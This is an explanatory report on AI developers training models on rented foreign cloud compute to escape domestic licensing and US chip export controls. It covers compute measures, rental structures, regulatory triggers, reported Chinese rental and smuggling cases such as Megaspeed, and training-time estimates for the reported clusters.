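# Training AI on rented foreign cloud compute to avoid domestic rules

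## What does renting compute abroad involve, and which rules can it avoid?

Training on rented foreign compute, or processing power, means training an AI model on another company's chips in another country. Cloud providers rent out compute over a network to customers around the world, so a developer can run a training job from a different continent. But much of the law on AI depends on geography. Governments control where advanced chips may go and regulate companies with offices on their territory, so a developer that trains abroad may avoid some of these rules.

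Chinese firms have reportedly rented computing power in Southeast Asia and Japan to use American chips that they could not buy. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for much of that business. A developer whose own government required a licence for training might also try renting abroad to avoid it. Whether that would work depends on how the domestic rule defines its scope.

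### What a training run is and how to count its size

A model consists largely of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the long calculation that sets them. The computer tries the model on a batch of data, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly and repeats. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns in a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

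The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word). Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

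The total also equals the number of chips times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, a chip often used for comparison, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 25,000 of them would need a little under four months.

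Training time is one reason for using so many chips, and memory is another. The model's 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model does not fit on one chip. Developers split the model and the data across thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step, and a slow connection leaves all of them idle. A training cluster therefore needs fast links between its servers, and thousands of chips scattered among unconnected buildings cannot replace it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, wrote that large training runs required chips in one physical place. That may be changing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to find at one site, so companies would probably have to spread training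 over several.

The largest training run on public record is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Laboratories mostly keep their figures secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The count covers both stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A reply there pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of them.

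The disclosure matters for any frontier AI licence, the official permission a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model above a set level of compute or capability. FLOP is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, but it is a poor gauge of capability because better algorithms get more out of each operation. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could miss capable models, and IT之家 reported that Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. Lowering the threshold brings more runs under the rule, but it also means accepting that a smaller cluster, and so a smaller rental, is enough to build something a government would want to know about.

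Export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which measures hardware rather than a training run. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. This puts operations of different bit lengths on one scale. An H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* describes a US licence exception that refers to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Lawyers also add up TPP across a whole facility. The new American rule applies above a total of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s.

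TPP measures computing capacity, while FLOP measures the amount of computation done. A modest cluster can therefore pass a FLOP threshold if it runs for long enough, while a huge one used to answer users' questions may never train a model.

### Who rents what from whom

A rental involves up to five parties. A chip seller such as Nvidia supplies the processors, usually through firms that build them into servers. An owner buys the servers, and a data-centre operator provides the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud provider sells computing time on the servers, which it either owns or rents from someone else. The tenant, here the AI developer, buys that computing time.

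One company often fills several of these roles. Google and Microsoft own buildings and servers and sell access to both. A neocloud, a newer and usually smaller provider that mainly rents out AI chips, may own its servers and keep them in another company's building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched a dataset on who uses AI chips, separate from an earlier one on who owns them, because ownership alone does not identify the user.

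Different rules bind different parties. An export control mainly binds whoever ships or transfers the chips, while a developer's licence binds the tenant. Governments can also place a know-your-customer (KYC) duty on the provider, requiring it to establish who the customer is, who owns that customer and, in some versions, what the service is for. Banks have long had such duties, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending them to compute providers. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, already contains one version. Applicants for certain chip licences must show that the recipient will screen out unauthorised remote users. They must also list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters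 there. Each reseller in the chain makes users harder to identify, because the owner of the servers may know only the reseller's name.

The contract can take several forms:

- In a plain cloud rental the tenant pays for computing time and receives "instances", virtual machines that software carves out of the provider's servers. The provider maintains the hardware and much of the software, and when the tenant leaves, the next customer gets the same chips.
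- A dedicated cluster is a set of servers that the provider reserves for one tenant, often for years. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes of Chinese customers in Southeast Asia reserving compute on contracts of five to seven years. The tenant may take the machines as "bare metal", which means that it runs all the software itself. Even then, Heim and colleagues observe, the provider keeps control of its network.
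- Colocation is closer to renting a warehouse. The operator supplies space, power and cooling for servers that belong to the tenant or to a third party, and it may sell no computing at all.

Frontier training needs thousands of chips for months, so it usually means renting a dedicated cluster. Such a contract gives a developer most of what ownership would, including exclusive use for about the useful life of the chips. But someone else still owns the chips, and whether a rule on selling or shipping chips applies depends on who owns them and where they are. In colocation, the tenant may own the servers, in which case someone has exported chips to it in the ordinary sense. Subscribing to a finished model and sending it questions is different from renting compute, and Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell such access from their definition of a compute provider.

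### One rental from start to finish

Suppose a developer in one country rents a cluster of 8,000 chips in another. The provider assigns the servers, connects them and issues login credentials. Engineers at the developer's office then upload the training program and the data. The 15 trillion tokens from the earlier example are about 60 terabytes of text, which would take about 13 hours to upload at 10 gigabits per second. The developer could also ship the data on physical drives.

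Once the run begins, the developer manages it from its home country. Its engineers monitor the error rate, save copies of the weights at intervals and restart from the last good copy when something breaks. Technicians at the data centre replace faulty parts, and they do not need to know what the machines are calculating. The provider's software records which customer is using which machines, for how long and whether the machines are working properly, because the provider needs this information for billing and maintenance.

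Training produces a file of model weights. In the example, the file is 400 gigabytes and takes between five and six minutes to send home over the same line. The developer can then delete its data from the cluster and run the model on other machines, in its own country or anywhere else. No chip has crossed a border since the provider installed its servers, so customs officers have had nothing to inspect.

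### Four triggers

Whether this arrangement avoids a given rule depends on the rule's trigger, the fact that makes it apply. Four are available.

| Trigger | Example | Does moving the training abroad change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Destination of the chips | A licence to ship advanced chips to China | Yes, if the developer can rent in a country that the chips may still reach |
| Seat of the developer | A licence for any company with its headquarters in the country, wherever it trains | No; the company itself would have to move |
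| Place of training | A licence for any run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP inside the country's borders | Yes |
| Market for the model | Safety duties for any model on sale to the country's residents | No, unless the developer gives up that market |

Rules often combine tests based on where the chips are going with tests based on where their user is headquartered. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the American rule of November extended licence requirements for advanced chips to five more destinations (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), but exempted shipments to qualifying users with American headquarters. The same rule requires a licence, anywhere in the world, for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre supplying significant compute to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate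 parent's headquarters, are in China or certain other countries. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid that requirement by moving from a Malaysian data centre to a Brazilian one. Splitting the work between sites may not help either, because the rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole.

A government can also control the trained model itself. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a control applies to a foreign customer that trains a model in an American data centre and then takes the weights home. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, noted a specific warning to US cloud providers about training models for the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. To make it harder to avoid the control by training outside the United States, a second provision extended US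 jurisdiction to certain weights produced abroad. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and BIS has rescinded most of it, including the control on weights.

The rules that are hardest to avoid by moving training abroad are also harder to enforce. A rule that applies where training takes place is comparatively easy to enforce, because a government can inspect data centres on its own soil, but it is also easy to avoid by training elsewhere. A rule based on where the developer is based still applies when training moves abroad. Breaches are harder to detect, however, because the regulator cannot enter the foreign data centre and the provider may have no duty to answer its questions. A rule that applies when a model is put on the market avoids some of this problem, since a product on sale is hard to hide, but it doesn't cover a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use.

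### Supplier rules and home rules

It also matters whose rule the developer is avoiding. A supplier rule comes from the country that controls the chips. The main examples are US export controls, which the Chinese firms reportedly avoided. BIS (2026) described its November rule as a way to stop developers from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. A home rule comes from the country where the developer is based. A frontier AI licence would normally be a home rule.

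Under a supplier rule, the government has power over the hardware but little over the developer. The United States can refuse an export licence or penalise a data centre that depends on American chips, but a laboratory in Hangzhou holds no American licence that could be revoked. Under a home rule, the government can question the developer's staff, fine the company and prosecute its directors, wherever the chips are, but it usually has no power over the foreign provider that knows about the training run.

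Motives also differ, since a firm under a supplier rule goes abroad for chips it cannot get at home, while a developer avoiding a licence may have plenty of chips at home and would be giving up convenient capacity for lighter regulation. An American company could be giving up a lot. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everywhere else. Heim and colleagues feared that strict rules in one country would drive developers and their workloads to countries with laxer ones, but they also called for research into how readily businesses would move.

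The Chinese cases are therefore good evidence on whether a developer can find, pay for and operate a large cluster in a foreign country, but weak evidence on whether it could defy a licence requirement at home. Tan, writing in May 2026, considered the rentals perfectly legal and not clandestine, so the tenants had little reason to hide them from their own government. A developer defying a seat-based licence would have to keep its training run secret from a regulator with power over its offices, bank accounts and employees, any of whom might disclose it.

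## What have Chinese AI firms been reported to do?

Newspapers and officials have described Chinese firms using Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Japan and Thailand. Most of this evidence comes from press reports citing unnamed sources. Only the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is also documented in corporate filings and public statements from investigators.

The reported conduct ranges from lawful to criminal, and headlines often don't distinguish between the two. Until November 2026, American law largely permitted Chinese firms to rent chips that stayed in a Malaysian data centre. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence is smuggling. Buying chips on a Chinese company's behalf is harder to classify. American law already required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going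 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). A Singaporean firm acting as a front for a Chinese buyer could therefore break the law even if no chips entered China.

### Hard drives carried to Malaysia

In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. The Wall Street Journal reported the trip that June, according to a 2026 Asia Times article. The engineers planned to take the finished models back to China, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). Neither Asia Times nor Fortune names the engineers' employer or the type of chip. If each server held the usual eight chips, the engineers rented about 2,400 chips.

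The amount of data is uncertain. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a TechRadar headline about "petabyte data transfers", but Asia Times and Fortune give no figure. A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, about 17 times the size of the text collection in the earlier example, so that much data would probably include images or video. Sending one petabyte over a 10-gigabit line would take more than nine days, which is slower than carrying it by plane.

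The Journal found no apparent breach of any law. The engineers carried data out of China and meant to bring models back in, but the chips stayed where they were. Commentators can easily mistake this kind of rental for smuggling. The title of the same OECD entry refers to "smuggled data", and one of the entry's machine-written assessments calls the affair illegal.

Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 18 June 2025 that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken domestic law. It said that Malaysian law did not class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. It also said that nobody may circumvent export controls, and offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods they control. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a host country that does not control the goods has little of its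 own law to enforce.

China's foreign ministry replied that it requires Chinese firms to follow local law and opposes coercing other countries into restricting their cooperation with China. It is unclear whether the Malaysian inquiry reached a conclusion. Asia Times revisited the case in 2026 and mentioned no charge or penalty.

### Alibaba and ByteDance in Singapore and Malaysia

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops Doubao, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The reported training was larger in scale and less improvised than the engineers' trip. According to Techzine, the newspaper relied on people with direct knowledge of the arrangements. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using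 Nvidia chips* adds that the two companies leased capacity in Singapore and Malaysia from non-Chinese operators. Such operators could legally buy the chips without the licence that a Chinese operator would have needed.

Operators in Singapore told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had until then been allowed to sell in China. Techzine gives a second reason: several Chinese companies were building larger models at once, and demand for training capacity was growing faster than China's infrastructure. Some of them might therefore have rented abroad even without export controls.

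Neither summary gives the number of chips, and accounts differ on how much the two companies depended on them. Tom's Hardware describes Qwen and Doubao as trained "at least in part" on offshore Nvidia chips. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied primarily on remote access in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. The Tom's Hardware wording is more cautious and fits the evidence better, because a developer can use several clusters for different stages of the same model, and nobody outside the companies has published a breakdown.

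According to the reports, the firms trained their base models abroad and sent the weights back to China, where chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could run the models for users. Private data is not allowed to leave China, so any further training on Chinese users' data had to happen there. DeepSeek, the laboratory behind the R1 model, was an exception. It had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American bans and still trained in China.

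Gary Wojtaszek, a data-centre executive, has described the same pattern on the record. He is a director of GDS Holdings, a large Chinese operator, and sits on the board of DayOne, a former GDS subsidiary with sites in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan. He told Asia Times that Chinese firms cannot import the chips, but "you can export your data to train your model" and then import the result. He is well placed to know, but he also has a commercial interest in the trade. He named no tenant, so his remark supports the general picture but does not confirm the Financial Times's account of any one company.

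### INF Tech in Indonesia and Tencent in Japan

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. According to Tan's summary, the company was training AI systems for finance and science. Tan considers that number of chips enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing frontier model, but far too small to train a new one.

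The internet group Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips, more than six times the size of INF Tech's cluster. The price works out to $80,000 a chip, or about $3 an hour for each chip if Tencent used them all continuously for three years. The hourly rate is only an illustration because Tan does not give the length of the contract, but the sum is far too large for a short experiment.

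Tan does not name the Japanese provider or the Indonesian data centre, and includes no response from INF Tech or Tencent. The figures are precise enough to suggest that the original reporters saw documents or spoke to people close to the deals, but this does not confirm the figures. A contract for access to 15,000 chips also does not show that all of them are installed and running.

Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. They may not have obtained it, since an inquiry or a tender can come to nothing, but the figure suggests that interest in foreign clouds extends well beyond the big technology companies.

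### Offers from Google and Microsoft

The Information reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups. Many smaller providers from the United States, Europe and Asia did the same.

The offers show that two of the largest American cloud companies considered this business open to them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such rentals were a form of smuggling. They don't show whether anyone accepted, or on what scale. Tan thinks Chinese firms have probably also rented compute inside the United States, where this was also legal, although there is much less information about that. Tan suspects that they prefer third countries because Washington can more easily gather intelligence on American soil. If so, a provider's nationality and the location of its servers matter to the firm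 renting the compute even when the law treats the options alike.

### Moonshot and the American review of August 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the newest Anthropic and OpenAI systems on benchmarks. A senior White House official then publicly accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of accessing the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the episode, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting.

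Obtaining restricted chips without a licence would have been a crime, but using them remotely in Thailand was legal at the time unless the Thai party had acquired them for Moonshot. Bloomberg reported that the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, so the accusation is not a finding by that department.

Stanciuc writes that Kimi K3 showed Chinese firms could still legally access Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The model's quality is weak evidence for this, because it indicates that the developer had a lot of compute or used it well, but not where the chips were, who owned them or how they got there.

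A few days after the accusation, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI firms reached Nvidia hardware overseas. Officials were compiling one list of countries with black markets that moved restricted chips physically into China, and another of countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely. Tracking smuggling is ordinary work for export enforcement, but it was unusual for an enforcement team to survey remote use, which broke no rule. Stanciuc notes that the Commerce Department had earlier shelved a draft rule to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

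Like the lists, the November rule treats countries with a higher risk of diversion separately from remote access. This similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lists influenced the rule.

### Smuggling into China

There is separate and in some respects stronger evidence that people have moved restricted chips into China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since the start of the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025. Its government believed that servers that might have contained Nvidia chips had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but did not know where they ended up. Fortune noted that local media had linked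 the case to DeepSeek.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That total is far higher than the figure in any court case. If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, it would be around a million chips, many times the number in any rental with a published count.

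Nanos and colleagues base part of their argument on public trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because Chinese customs records where a server was made, while Taiwanese customs records its next stop. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. Ordinary servers can lawfully take that route, but the servers moving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that Nanos and colleagues believe only AI hardware commands. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

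The prices are a good reason to suspect that AI servers make up much of this trade, but not all of those servers were necessarily contraband. The Trump administration had cleared exports of one advanced chip, the H200, to China, so some expensive servers may have entered legally. Average prices also can't be used to identify buyers or sellers. Nanos and colleagues don't count chips that Malaysian companies own and rent out remotely, so the estimate is separate from the rental cases above.

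### What critics allege about Megaspeed, and what it denies

Rental, purchase on another company's behalf and smuggling are hard to separate in the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that acquired large amounts of Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia. In an October 2025 letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). Megaspeed's 2024 accounts listed seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

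Earlier that month, the New York Times had reported that Commerce officials were examining whether Megaspeed helped Chinese firms get around the export controls. The newspaper cited more than six current and former officials and others familiar with the companies, all anonymous, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025).

The suspicion that chips went on to China rests partly on Megaspeed importing far more Nvidia hardware than its usage data accounted for, according to Crypto News Navigator, which was repeating other outlets' reporting. Investigators also found a Chinese company with the same branding that advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a site in Shanghai. This evidence is circumstantial, because chips unused in Malaysia may be in China, in storage, or in a building that still lacks power. Malaysia's investment and trade ministry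 saw no clear evidence of violations at that point and invited anyone with credible information to come forward.

The Megaspeed case became a political scandal in November 2026, after news organisations reported that the company's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. Some reports also alleged that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence, which Reuters could not verify and Beijing rejects. Even if the allegation were true, it would not show where any chips went.

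Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls, and that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Megaspeed has also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. That audit could be more informative than most of the testimony so far if someone independent checks the serial numbers against the machines. The same article reports that a Chinese national has been charged over 917 smuggled servers, but those charges do not establish anything about Megaspeed.

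### What the filings and internal records reveal

Corporate filings show a financial link between Megaspeed and Alibaba. On 18 June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge gives Apex a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain contractual obligations. Cheong and Liang (2026) found that it was still active on 11 November 2026, in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*.

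Culper Research, an American short-seller, had drawn attention to the link in May 2026. According to Culper, Alibaba may have paid for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips by passing billions of dollars through Apex. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claims need independent support. The pledge provides some, but a prudent customer might also demand such a pledge after paying a supplier in advance.

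Internal records that Reuters reviewed cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025 and include $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, gives the same total in Singapore dollars. Some of the largest entries involve Apex, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power. Further entries concern capacity in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

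Each sum works out to about $3.45 million per system. At that price, a "system" is probably a full rack of servers. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack holds 72 chips, so the 440 systems would contain nearly 32,000 chips, about twice as many as Tencent's reported cluster in Japan. If the deposit was for the same kind of system, it covered roughly the full price of the equipment, so the customer was in effect paying for its supplier's machines.

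That arrangement is relevant to who the real buyer was. If Megaspeed bought, owned and controlled the machines and sold computing time to Alibaba, the deal looks like an ordinary dedicated cluster. If Megaspeed was buying on Alibaba's behalf, the earlier licence requirement could apply even though the machines never left Southeast Asia. The arrangement isn't proof of an offence, since a provider about to buy billions of dollars' worth of servers for one customer has good reason to want the money first.

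The records don't show who used the computing power or whether Chinese firms accessed it remotely, and they contain no evidence that hardware arrived in China. They are contract approvals, so some of the equipment may never have been delivered. They also list purchases from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Megaspeed, Alibaba, Aivres and Inspur did not respond to Reuters's requests for comment on the records.

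### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted semiconductors. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments described these events in their joint statement but did not disclose what the inspectors found. They promised to act on any crime that "may have occurred". As of 24 November, Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

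On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were helping, or would come to help, divert advanced chips to unauthorised uses or users. A committee of officials from several departments makes these decisions and can act without giving notice or inviting comments. The listing is an official judgement of risk, with a much lower threshold than a criminal conviction. Alibaba disputes it, maintains that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and has promised to use every legal avenue to protect its rights.

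Singapore's police and customs service began investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. They were not acting on another government's request, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its officers are therefore investigating possible offences under Singapore law, and clearing someone of those would not settle whether they broke US export controls.

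Singapore authorities have so far found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed offences over the declarations. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that the authorities cited the limited information they had. They had asked for information about Supermicro, an American server maker, in 2025 and received little help, so this finding may reflect missing records as much as innocence. The police did warn Huang for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

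Investigators have publicly established that Megaspeed attracted suspicion early and that its former chief executive misled the police about her own position, but not that the company sent chips to China.

### How strong the evidence is in each case

Official findings are the strongest evidence, followed by company filings, named sources and unnamed sources. None of the rentals in the table below is supported by an official finding. The only named source, Wojtaszek, described the practice in general, so the table does not cite him for any particular company. "Second-hand press report" means that the available account repeats another outlet's story without explaining its sources.

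| Case | Reported scale | Best public evidence | Lawful at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Malaysia, March 2025 | About 300 Nvidia servers | Second-hand press report; the Malaysian ministry confirmed only that it was checking | Apparently yes |
| Alibaba and ByteDance in Singapore and Malaysia | No chip count | Unnamed sources with direct knowledge | Yes, as leases from non-Chinese operators |
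| INF Tech in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Second-hand press report | Yes, according to Tan |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200 chips for $1.2 billion | Second-hand press report | Yes, according to Tan |
| Google and Microsoft | Offers to Chinese firms; no volume | Press report | Yes |
| Moonshot through Thailand | No chip count | Public accusation by a White House official | Remote use, yes; the alleged acquisition of hardware, no |
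| Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba's Apex | Entries of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion | Company filing for the pledge; internal records for the sums | Unresolved; it depends partly on whose purchases they were |
| Alleged diversion of Megaspeed's chips to China | Unknown | Unnamed sources; an official finding of risk only | No, if it happened without a licence |

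## How large a model can be trained on rented foreign chips?

INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia (about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips) and Tencent's in Japan (15,000) are the only two rentals with both a reported chip count and chip type, so we can roughly estimate what each could train. INF Tech's cluster could probably pretrain a model like the best Chinese ones of mid-2026 in two to six months. Tencent's could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three months if it ran well.

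### The training-time formula

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

To calculate total FLOP, count six operations per token for each active weight, meaning each weight used to process that token, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for any one token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, so the smaller number goes into the formula. Reinforcement learning takes extra operations because the model also has to generate its own answers.

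**Peak speed** is the most operations a chip can do each second. For a Blackwell chip, 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> is a reasonable figure for 16-bit arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses that figure for the B300, a later Blackwell chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the GB200, another version, as equal to 2.53 H100s, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

Some published calculations use a figure twice as large. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026) puts the B200 at 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which matches Nvidia's figure for a mode that skips weights set to zero. Ordinary training does not use that mode. Using the larger figure in the formula would halve every training time below. Training in 8-bit arithmetic can actually be up to twice as fast, though it is harder to keep accurate.

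**Utilisation** is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in useful work. They lose time waiting for data and for each other, and a run that crashes takes a while to get back to full speed. A common assumption is 40%, but the Beam developers achieved 21% in steady running and 18% on average, including the slow periods after restarts. Beam is one model and may not be typical, but its figures show that a developer with modern chips can fall far short of 40%.

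### The two clusters

At 40% utilisation, INF Tech's 2,300 chips do 2,300 × (2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4, or about 2.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations a second. They would take 56 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about 560 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Tencent's 15,000 chips do about 1.35 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in 86 days.

| Utilisation | 2,300 chips to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,300 chips to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 15,000 chips to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
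|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 days | 447 days | 69 days |
| 40% | 56 days | 559 days | 86 days |
| 30% | 75 days | 745 days | 114 days |
| 18% (Beam's average) | 124 days | 1,242 days | 191 days |

The type of chip matters as much as the number. The four engineers in Malaysia probably had about as many chips as INF Tech, some 2,400, but the type is unknown. TechSpot reported that offshore clusters typically used chips from the H100 and A100 families. At 40% utilisation, 2,400 H100s would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about four months, while the same number of older A100s would need more than a year.

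A developer could in principle train a model on 2,300 Blackwell chips for 560 days, but the model would be out of date when it was finished, because frontier training compute would grow about twelvefold during the run at its recent pace. Waiting for a larger cluster or better algorithms would often produce a better model sooner. Epoch AI uses this kind of trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing, and notes that an end to the trend towards longer runs could push developers to use more chips instead.

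### Are 2,300 chips too few for a new frontier model?

Tan's first claim, that INF Tech's cluster could fine-tune a frontier model, is easily true. Fine-tuning a model of Kimi K3's size on 100 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which 2,300 chips could do in roughly eight hours.

Tan's other claim, that the cluster is "orders of magnitude" too small to train a new frontier model, largely holds for the largest American runs. Training Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would occupy the cluster for more than seven years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 64,000 Blackwell chips, 28 times as many as INF Tech had. If the biggest undisclosed runs have reached 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, finishing one in the same time would take 56 times as many. Both multiples are between one and two orders of magnitude, so Tan's wording is a little strong even for these runs.

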